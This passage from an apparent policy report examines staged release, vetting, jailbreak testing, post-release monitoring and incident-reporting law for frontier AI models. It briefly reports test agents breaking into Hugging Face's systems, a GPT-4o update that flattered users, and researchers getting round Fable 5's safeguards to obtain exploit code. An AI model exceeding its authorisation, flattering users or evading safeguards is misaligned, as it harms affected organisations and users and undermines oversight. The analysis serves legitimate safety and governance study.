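The purpose was to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a model as good at exploiting them. Members could scan their own software and open-source code, and test their systems by attacking them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Members agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

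Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It planned to release other models of that class once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It would first test those safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model. The launch terms set no target for how many flaws members should repair before this wider release.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that, for most members, a major attack on that organisation alone could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. With some 200 members, Glasswing reached at most about one in a thousand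 of them.

In the same announcement, Anthropic admitted that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later, a Mythos-class model was available to the public.

### One model under two names

That model was Claude Fable 5. Glasswing members could use the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier detected such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

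Anthropic supported the release with results from tests in which people tried to defeat the classifiers. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that works across many kinds of request. Another outside tester sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, the UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent them all, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch an attacker in time.

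Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic had "yet to develop" a week earlier, were "robust enough" partly because they were imprecise. Anthropic had said on 2 June that the safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, but Fable 5's diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. OpenAI later left Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, out of three comparisons on scientific tests because they refused most of the questions. For a time Anthropic limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models. It has since narrowed the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms.

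One reason for the broad block was an ability Anthropic had not explicitly trained. Adeno-associated viruses carry gene therapies into cells, and Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The same skill might help somebody design a dangerous virus, and Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a short list of questions about weapons was enough. Blocking a whole subject can cover abilities nobody has discovered yet, but it also blocks their benefits.

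Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 continue this arrangement and again share one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is on general sale, while vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to the safeguards. Users who avoid the blocked areas therefore seem to lose very little.

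### How companies vet users

Anthropic has sorted security specialists into three tiers since 6 October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out these terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
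| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply proof of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

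Applicants must also secure their accounts, since a thief who takes over a vetted account gets its privileges. Organisations in the upper two tiers must confirm that they use phishing-resistant logins, control the devices involved and carry out background checks.

These checks can establish who an applicant is and whether they do security work, but not what they intend to do next, so Anthropic maintains some controls after approval. It normally requires users to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, forbids activities such as extortion in every tier, and may withdraw access.

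A developer can avoid much of this vetting by giving users only the model's results. Since 21 August, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot type instructions to the model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that this is much less risky because a malicious user cannot steer the model. For the same reason, customers are unlikely to discover the model's other abilities.

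### OpenAI's limited releases

OpenAI at first gave more people access. In April it began expanding Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted defenders, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Users who passed more thorough verification could use more powerful functions.

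The first release of GPT-5.6, on 26 June, was much narrower. At the US government's request, OpenAI offered the model to about 20 partners, all approved by the government, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI planned a general release within weeks and used the preview to find out whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still finish normal work.

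After this limited release, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series, refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. A limited stage gives a company time to act on such a finding before public release. But SecureBio found the weakness with a prepared set of prompts, so finding it did not require 20 partners to use the model in their daily work.

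In August OpenAI introduced two tiers of access for defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes filters around a model, but the model still refuses some requests because of its training. Red offers models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results for a set of advanced requests, such as writing a chain of exploits or getting past a login. Blue made little difference on these requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Red.

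OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with some functions restricted. Paying users could soon have the model review and patch code, but it refused to write a working exploit to prove that a flaw was real. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that a small group of testers would get the advanced functions first, followed by Blue users. Under OpenAI's current rules, Astra relaxes its refusals for Blue users only if their organisation also has Red approval, and GPT-6.2 Astra relaxes them only for Red users. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so most independent researchers get the newest models with ordinary safeguards.

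OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind, its specialised model for the life sciences, to qualifying American companies in April and to eligible organisations worldwide in September. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires applicants to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved staff. A separate scheme gives vetted biology organisations access to OpenAI's general models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires these organisations to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access.

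### What a small group will miss

Suppose that a fraction q of the people in a group would come upon a particular ability in the course of their work. If they work independently, the earlier formula for rare abilities, with users in place of prompts, gives the chance that at least one of m users finds it:

1 − (1 − q)^m

If one in 10,000 members of the public would find the ability, a group of 200 people chosen at random has about a 2% chance of finding it, while a group of a million is almost certain to.

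If the ability concerns software security and one specialist in 100 would find it, there is an 87% chance that at least one person in a group of 200 specialists will. If it concerns teaching or cookery, each security specialist may have almost no chance of finding it, and recruiting more of them will hardly help. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that Glasswing was well suited to exploring a danger Anthropic already knew about and poorly suited to finding surprises elsewhere, whether useful or harmful.

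Vetted users also have reasons to behave well, so they may not reveal how others would misuse a system. Twenty approved companies would have been very unlikely to start a craze like the one for using Grok to undress women in photos. Developers hire testers to imitate attackers, but the testers can only try the kinds of misuse they think of.

A small group has an advantage when its members have something the public lacks. Anthropic measured its models' skill with viral shells using unpublished data on candidates developed by Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. Ordinary users, however many, could not have run that test because they did not have the data.

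The split between Fable and Mythos is better than the original Glasswing at revealing unexpected abilities. Millions of people can try the same underlying model on any subject that isn't blocked, while vetted specialists try it on the blocked ones. However, if the model has a dangerous ability in a subject that nobody thought to block, everybody gets access to it at once.

Vetting users also does not prevent a model from overstepping its instructions. In 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now treats unauthorised action by a model as a separate danger from malicious users, one that needs safeguards before release as well as after.

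### What should widen access

Both companies rely heavily on evidence that their safeguards resist jailbreaks. This is the right test for known dangers, but it is weak evidence of safety against unknown ones, because a classifier trained to recognise requests about hacking will not stop a request that nobody realises is dangerous.

Before widening the release, the developer needs to look at what current users are finding. If they still report important new abilities every week, many more probably remain undiscovered, and waiting is sensible. If reports have stopped despite heavy and varied use, the case for a wider release is stronger. The next group should also differ from the last one, for example by adding teachers or doctors to a group of engineers, because more engineers would mostly repeat the first group's uses.

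When early release is meant to give defenders a head start, decisions to widen access should also depend on progress with repairs. Access would then widen much as it does under Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, except that the companies would set their own limit. Neither Glasswing's launch terms nor OpenAI's plans for Astra included a measure of repair progress.

### Who has to wait

Restricted access lets companies decide who benefits. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of Glasswing's eleven founding partners, also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Anthropic defends its selection by saying it chose organisations whose software many people depend on, which is reasonable for a first group. It has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

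Involving a government changes who decides which users get access, but outsiders still have no say. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that customers needed clearance from the US government before they could use GPT-5.6. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), arguing that the process keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad, but accepted it as a short-term step towards a general release.

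Organisations outside the United States have often waited longer for access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly received access to Mythos Preview around the time of the June expansion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). After a US directive forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 that month, the company restored access first to some American organisations. Eligible non-US companies waited nearly five months for GPT-Rosalind.

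Many defenders with access to frontier models still face frequent refusals, Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that its limits on Astra also block some legitimate defensive work.

The companies have partly addressed these complaints. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did. Volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure such software. But these measures came months after the first partners had started work, so the people they help benefit less from early access.

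### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June Anthropic repeated its forecast of 6 to 12 months, this time for how long it would take many other AI companies to have models of the Mythos class. OpenAI announced 24 days later, 80 days after the launch of Glasswing, that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test of writing exploits for Chrome's web engine, while using about a third as many output tokens.

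The forecast was about "many" rivals, not one, so it may still prove right about the others. Defenders also had longer than 80 days in one sense, because OpenAI gave Sol to only about 20 partners at first and has kept safeguards on its public models. The more important date for defenders is when somebody offers an equally capable model without safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has done so, but an attacker with a good jailbreak could get around the safeguards before anyone does.

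Anthropic was reporting flaws in open-source software much faster than maintainers were known to be fixing them, so at that rate a longer head start alone would have lengthened the backlog. In June Anthropic said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

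## Watching released systems for new benefits and new harms

Once millions of people use a model, its developer can learn from what they do with it. Post-release monitoring is the systematic observation of how people use a released system and what it turns out to do. An unusual use affects the developer's decisions only if somebody notices it, judges that it matters and tells someone who can act on it.

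Anthropic's response to the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 shows how a developer can detect, investigate, stop and disclose a harm after release. In mid-September the company noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent, and spent about ten days investigating the extent of the operation. The attackers had targeted about thirty organisations and used the model to do most of the work. Anthropic closed the accounts, informed victims and worked with the authorities. It disclosed the campaign publicly in November.

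Anthropic chose what to look for, judged how serious the activity was and decided whom to tell. Nobody outside the company could have done this, because nobody else had access to the conversations.

Unexpected benefits have no reporting path comparable to the one for harms. Someone who discovers that a model can read old handwriting may post about it, but the developer might not see the post. OpenAI developed GPT-3's programming ability into Codex because its own staff saw its potential.

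### Analysing conversations in bulk

Anthropic introduced a tool called Clio in December 2024 to study how people use Claude without having employees read their conversations. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few people, checks the descriptions for private information and arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy for analysts to browse.

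Clio, unlike a misuse filter, forms its categories from the conversations themselves, so it can reveal uses nobody had thought of. Early results included dream interpretation, help running Dungeons & Dragons games, and a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The network had escaped notice because each conversation looked innocent by itself.

Anthropic also compared Clio's groups with the results of its safety filters. The filters too often flagged some harmless groups, including requests for help with job applications. This kind of comparison can reveal benefits lost to overly strict filters, as well as dangers the filters miss.

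Later work has mostly used such methods to study the economy. Anthropic's Economic Index, begun in 2025, uses Clio to track which work tasks people bring to Claude. OpenAI and academic economists published a similar study of ChatGPT that year, using automated classifiers to analyze the messages.

Clio is poor at finding rare uses. If it samples a million conversations and needs at least 50 similar ones to form a group, a use must occur about once in 20,000 conversations to be visible. In a service with 100 million daily conversations, that is 5,000 times a day. To find rarer uses, a company can sample more conversations or accept smaller groups, but smaller groups protect privacy less well.

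The method also records what people asked for but not what happened after the conversation. If a thousand people ask about a rash, Clio can count them but cannot measure how many got the right diagnosis. A company also cannot analyse conversations it has agreed not to keep.

### Misuse reports, bounties and outside researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Such reports help other companies recognise the same methods. But they cover only misuse that the company detected and chose to disclose, so a rise in reported cases may reflect either more misuse or better detection.

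The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to comply with EU law, lists other sources of information, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, public forums, software repositories and known malware. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers also follow public leaderboards for AI agents and retest released models when somebody invents a better scaffold.

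A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its model to answer ten questions about biological dangers. The offer gave nobody a reason to report an ability outside those ten questions. A bounty for unexpected abilities would need judges to decide afterwards how important each discovery was, and it would be hard to tell people in advance what they might earn.

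Independent researchers have more freedom to look for the unexpected, but they need access. Companies that sign the EU Code agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their riskiest models. This includes the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days unless publishing would be unusually dangerous.

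### What nobody can see with open weights

When somebody downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, the developer receives no record of the conversations, so it cannot analyse them with a tool like Clio. It also has no account to close if that person misuses the model. The developer can still look for public traces, such as modified copies of the model, forum discussions, or malware that contains signs of AI use. Because criminals hide what they do, these traces will tend to show benefits more than harms.

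Cloud providers could do some of this monitoring. Goemans and colleagues discuss inspecting a customer's records only when a warning from an automated content filter coincides with a sudden rise in computing use. They see serious obstacles in privacy law, contracts and cost, and they doubt that misuse will always need enough computing to stand out. People with their own hardware would also escape this monitoring.

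The problem is milder for hosted models, but an attacker can still divide a job among several companies' models so that each company sees only a harmless-looking part.

### What companies must report, and when

A company's monitoring helps the rest of society only if the company shares what it finds. The EU and several American states now require companies to share some findings, but their rules mainly cover incidents, which are events that have already happened.

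| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Report goes to | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
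| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. These deadlines come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which notes that companies may choose other ways to comply.

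The first report covers the basic facts and the company's response. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must explain the cause and describe any related pattern found through monitoring, such as a series of near misses. The Code's recitals, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, explain that companies need to keep records beforehand because the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time anyone recognises an incident.

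The American laws apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to inform law enforcement if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline but is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

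New York's 72-hour period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. Members of the public may also report incidents. The new office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

The definition of an incident is much narrower than the deadlines suggest. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers four kinds of event, in terms that closely follow California's:

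- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

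The espionage campaign of 2025 would probably not have qualified, since nobody has reported deaths or damage on that scale. The limits of the definition became an issue in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered its narrowness a mistake.

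Chen (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 November, California announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### Reporting a danger before it does harm

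Suppose a user discovers that a model released six months ago can plan an attack on a water system. The developer confirms the finding, and nobody has yet tried such an attack. Whether the developer must tell a government depends on where the developer operates.

A company that follows the EU Code would have to report the discovery, though not by a fixed date. Before releasing a model, the company gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has seriously undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include new abilities gained through tools or extra computing time, near misses, and better testing methods that cast doubt on earlier results. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the company must add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

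The timing requirement is weak. The company should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", then give it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. A company that takes two months to investigate and approve the update could argue that it has complied. The company must also supply a new report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, so six months is the outer limit in most cases.

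In California and New York, the developer would probably not have to report the discovery as an incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California does not require companies to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law protects certain employees who report such a danger, but not outside model-evaluation firms, which may be the first to find it.

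Other duties in the two states cover part of the gap. Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. They must also send the state a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But if users find a dangerous ability in an unchanged model, neither duty may apply, because there is no new release and the danger may be unrelated to internal use. The exception is a model that deceives its developer, which can be a reportable incident before anybody is hurt.

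New York nearly adopted a broader rule. An earlier text from the New York State Senate defined a safety incident as any of several kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The amendments replaced this definition. Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations without being specific enough. But the new office may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so it could perhaps restore some early warning without another law.

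Governments have good reason not to require a report on every new ability, since developers would send regulators thousands of trivial ones and a detailed description of a dangerous technique would be dangerous if it leaked. The EU Code's test excludes most trivial reports because it depends on whether the discovery undermines the case for release. Combining that test with a deadline like New York's would warn governments early enough for the warning to be useful.

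Outsiders may learn little even from the incidents that companies do report. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature. The state publishes an annual summary without names, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains, and New York will begin doing so in 2028. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and public safety, but it prevents independent researchers from noticing a pattern that officials have missed.

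### What companies promise to look for

Companies also make their own commitments in safety frameworks, which are published policies for managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. They took the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and weighted them by importance. A statement that a company "may" do something earned less than a firm promise. One researcher gave the first score on each criterion, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

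Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve greatly by copying one another.

Provision for unknown risks was among the weakest parts. On commitments to search for entirely new kinds of risk, such as through open-ended testing, nine companies scored zero and the others no more than 10%. Two further criteria concerned the period after release:

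| | Highest scores | Companies scoring 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| A process for identifying new kinds of risk after release | Meta and Cohere, 50% each | 9 of 12 |
| A way to add newly found risks to the company's risk models | Meta, 75% | 10 of 12 |

Even Meta's process had a high threshold: it began only when a model could carry out a whole threat scenario from start to finish. Some earlier promises had also disappeared. OpenAI's first framework included a dedicated programme for identifying new categories of risk. The previous version of Google DeepMind's framework listed the kinds of evidence the company would monitor, but a later version reduced the list to the phrase "post-market monitoring".

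These scores rate companies' written frameworks rather than their practice. Anthropic, for example, was not among the top scorers on finding new risks after release, although it has run Clio since 2024. Scoring also involves judgement, and the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment.

But the written promises matter legally, because under SB 53 California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. If the framework doesn't include a promise to look for new risks, the company doesn't break it by failing to look.

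### How medicine handles surprises

Drug regulators have dealt with unforeseen effects for decades. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children were born with severe defects before the maker withdrew it there in November 1961, after doctors in Germany and Australia had independently linked the defects to the drug.

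In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave thalidomide to a leprosy patient who could not sleep, and found that the patient's painful skin inflammation improved. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug for this complication of leprosy in 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in 2006. Because thalidomide can cause birth defects, patients, doctors and pharmacies had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. The drug's action on a protein called cereblon is involved in both the birth defects and the effect on myeloma. Some AI abilities are similar in that the same ability can bring both benefits and harms.

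Pfizer was developing sildenafil for heart disease when men in early trials reported erections as a side effect. The company ran new trials, and the FDA approved the drug for erectile dysfunction, as Viagra, in 1998 and for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs in 2005. Pfizer discovered the first of these uses before the drug went on sale, so sildenafil is an example of careful testing more than of post-release monitoring. The discovery depended on researchers recording every effect the men reported, including those unrelated to the heart.

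After a drug is approved, new harms and new benefits are handled differently. An American drug company must tell the FDA within 15 days of learning of an adverse event that is both serious and unexpected, whether or not it thinks the drug caused it. An event is "unexpected" if it is not in the drug's current labelling. Doctors and patients can also report events directly to the FDA.

Statisticians then look for effects that people report unusually often with one drug. A simple measure is:

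proportional reporting ratio = (a ÷ (a + b)) ÷ (c ÷ (c + d))

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to a given effect, b is the number of its other reports, and c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. If 20 of a drug's 200 reports mention liver damage, and 1,000 of the 100,000 reports for all other drugs do, the ratio is 10. That is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the drug caused the damage, because publicity can also produce a burst of reports.

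A new benefit of a drug usually begins with off-label use, which means prescribing the drug for a purpose the regulator has not approved. American doctors may do this, but drug companies generally may not advertise it. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21% of prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that 73% of these had little or no scientific support. To get such a use approved, a company has to run trials and apply to the FDA. If the FDA approves the use, the company can advertise it and may get a period of protection from competitors.

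This arrangement lets people explore new uses while keeping "some doctors find it helpful" separate from "trials show that it works", a distinction that reports of AI's benefits rarely make. But once a drug's patents have expired, few companies will pay to test a new use that their competitors could then sell.

### Planning for changes in advance

Makers of medical devices that contain AI want to keep improving the software after approval. In December 2022, Congress changed the law so that the FDA can approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might retrain a program that detects strokes to work with a new type of scanner, but it could not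 use the plan to add tumour detection, because that would be a new purpose.

Such a plan covers changes that the developer foresees and controls, so it can't be used to approve an ability that a stranger will discover next year. But the developer could agree in advance on how to respond to a discovery. For example, it might promise to repeat its tests within a week if anybody shows that the model can break into a well-defended network, and to restrict the function until it has the results.

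The EU Code has a rough equivalent. A Model Report must list foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold, and the company must revise the report if one of them occurs. The report must also describe how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months. Unlike the FDA, the AI Office does not approve these plans in advance.

### Where the comparison fails

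AI regulators cannot rely on voluntary reports the way drug regulators can. A side effect usually harms the person who takes the drug, so that person has a reason to report it. An AI-assisted crime usually harms someone other than the user. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, and the user has a strong reason not to report it.

A model's abilities vary with its set-up, whereas a pill is the same substance wherever people take it. Drug regulators also share a standard dictionary of medical terms, so they can count the same effect across countries. AI developers have no agreed equivalent for abilities, so a reporting ratio for models would combine reports of different abilities.

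Unlike drug companies, developers of hosted models can count nearly every use of their product, so they could work out how often a problem occurs. The FDA's voluntary drug reports can't provide that rate because they don't show how many people took a drug without trouble. Developers of open-weight models can't count uses this way, and they know even less than drug companies, which at least have sales figures.

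### Recording benefits

Neither the EU Code nor the laws of California and New York provide a way to report an unforeseen benefit. The Code requires companies to describe a model's abilities and how people have used it, so an unexpected benefit could appear in a Model Report, but the AI Office collects that information to judge risk. Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage studies come closer to recording benefits, but they are voluntary and mostly track what people try to do with AI rather than whether it helped.

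Records of blocked requests could show regulators some of the benefits that restrictions prevent. When Fable 5 diverted harmless biology questions to an older model, Anthropic could count them and see what researchers were trying to do. Regulators could ask for such figures alongside incident reports.

They could also let users submit evidence that a restricted function is beneficial, much as a drug company applies for approval of a new use for a drug. Companies would have an interest in exaggerating, so the evidence would need a comparison group. Hong and colleagues designed their trial with laboratory novices to measure a danger, but the same design would work equally well for measuring how much a model helps students, nurses or engineers.

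## Correcting or withdrawing a released model

Monitoring protects people only if somebody can act on what it finds. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it in many ways short of switching it off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sorted these measures into five kinds, and companies have since used most of them:

| Correction | Examples | Later use |
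|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking an account, or keeping access only for an approved list | Anthropic closed the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign |
| Limits on frequency | Capping prompts per hour or the number of users | Companies cap use routinely, but mostly to ration computing |
| Limits on functions | Filtering outputs, or preventing users from training the model further | xAI restricted Grok's editing of photographs in January 2026 |
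| Limits on uses | Banning high-stakes applications, or cutting off tools such as web browsing | Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, though as a contract term and not after an incident |
| Shutdown | Taking the model off the market, cutting the power or deleting it | Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

A developer can combine these measures. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, which makes user-built agents practical for the first time. Some people then use these agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

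One framework for correcting or withdrawing a released model has four steps, modelled on how security teams handle break-ins. First, the developer decides what evidence would trigger a correction, who may order it, and what customers will use instead. Second, it monitors the model. Third, if it confirms a problem, it contains the damage, for example by closing an account, and then fixes the cause, which may mean retraining the model. Fourth, it has outsiders test the repair before restoring service, and it works out why its earlier checks failed.

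O'Brien and colleagues also want staff to rehearse general responses to dangers nobody has thought of, including temporary limits to impose while they investigate. They suggest a low threshold for mild corrections and a high one for shutdown, because people would learn to ignore warnings if false alarms were frequent. In another of their cases, a team leader on the night shift shuts a model down without waking the chief executive.

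A model becomes harder to shut down as people come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either.

### OpenAI reverses an update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The model had always been able to flatter, so the update changed its tendencies rather than its abilities. The case still shows how a company can find and undo a fault that its tests missed.

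The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, probably combined to weaken the reward that had kept flattery in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the other results were favourable. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because people often like being flattered.

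OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault therefore lasted about five days from the start of the release, in a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

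This was an easy case because ordinary users could see the fault in their own conversations and OpenAI still had an earlier version without it. Going back to an earlier version may not help with a newly discovered ability. If somebody invents a scaffold that makes a model dangerous, it may also work on the model's predecessor. O'Brien and colleagues describe a company that refuses to restore any older model until it has checked them all.

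### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models.

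Accounts of the following day conflict. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites an official who said the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, without explaining the threat. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

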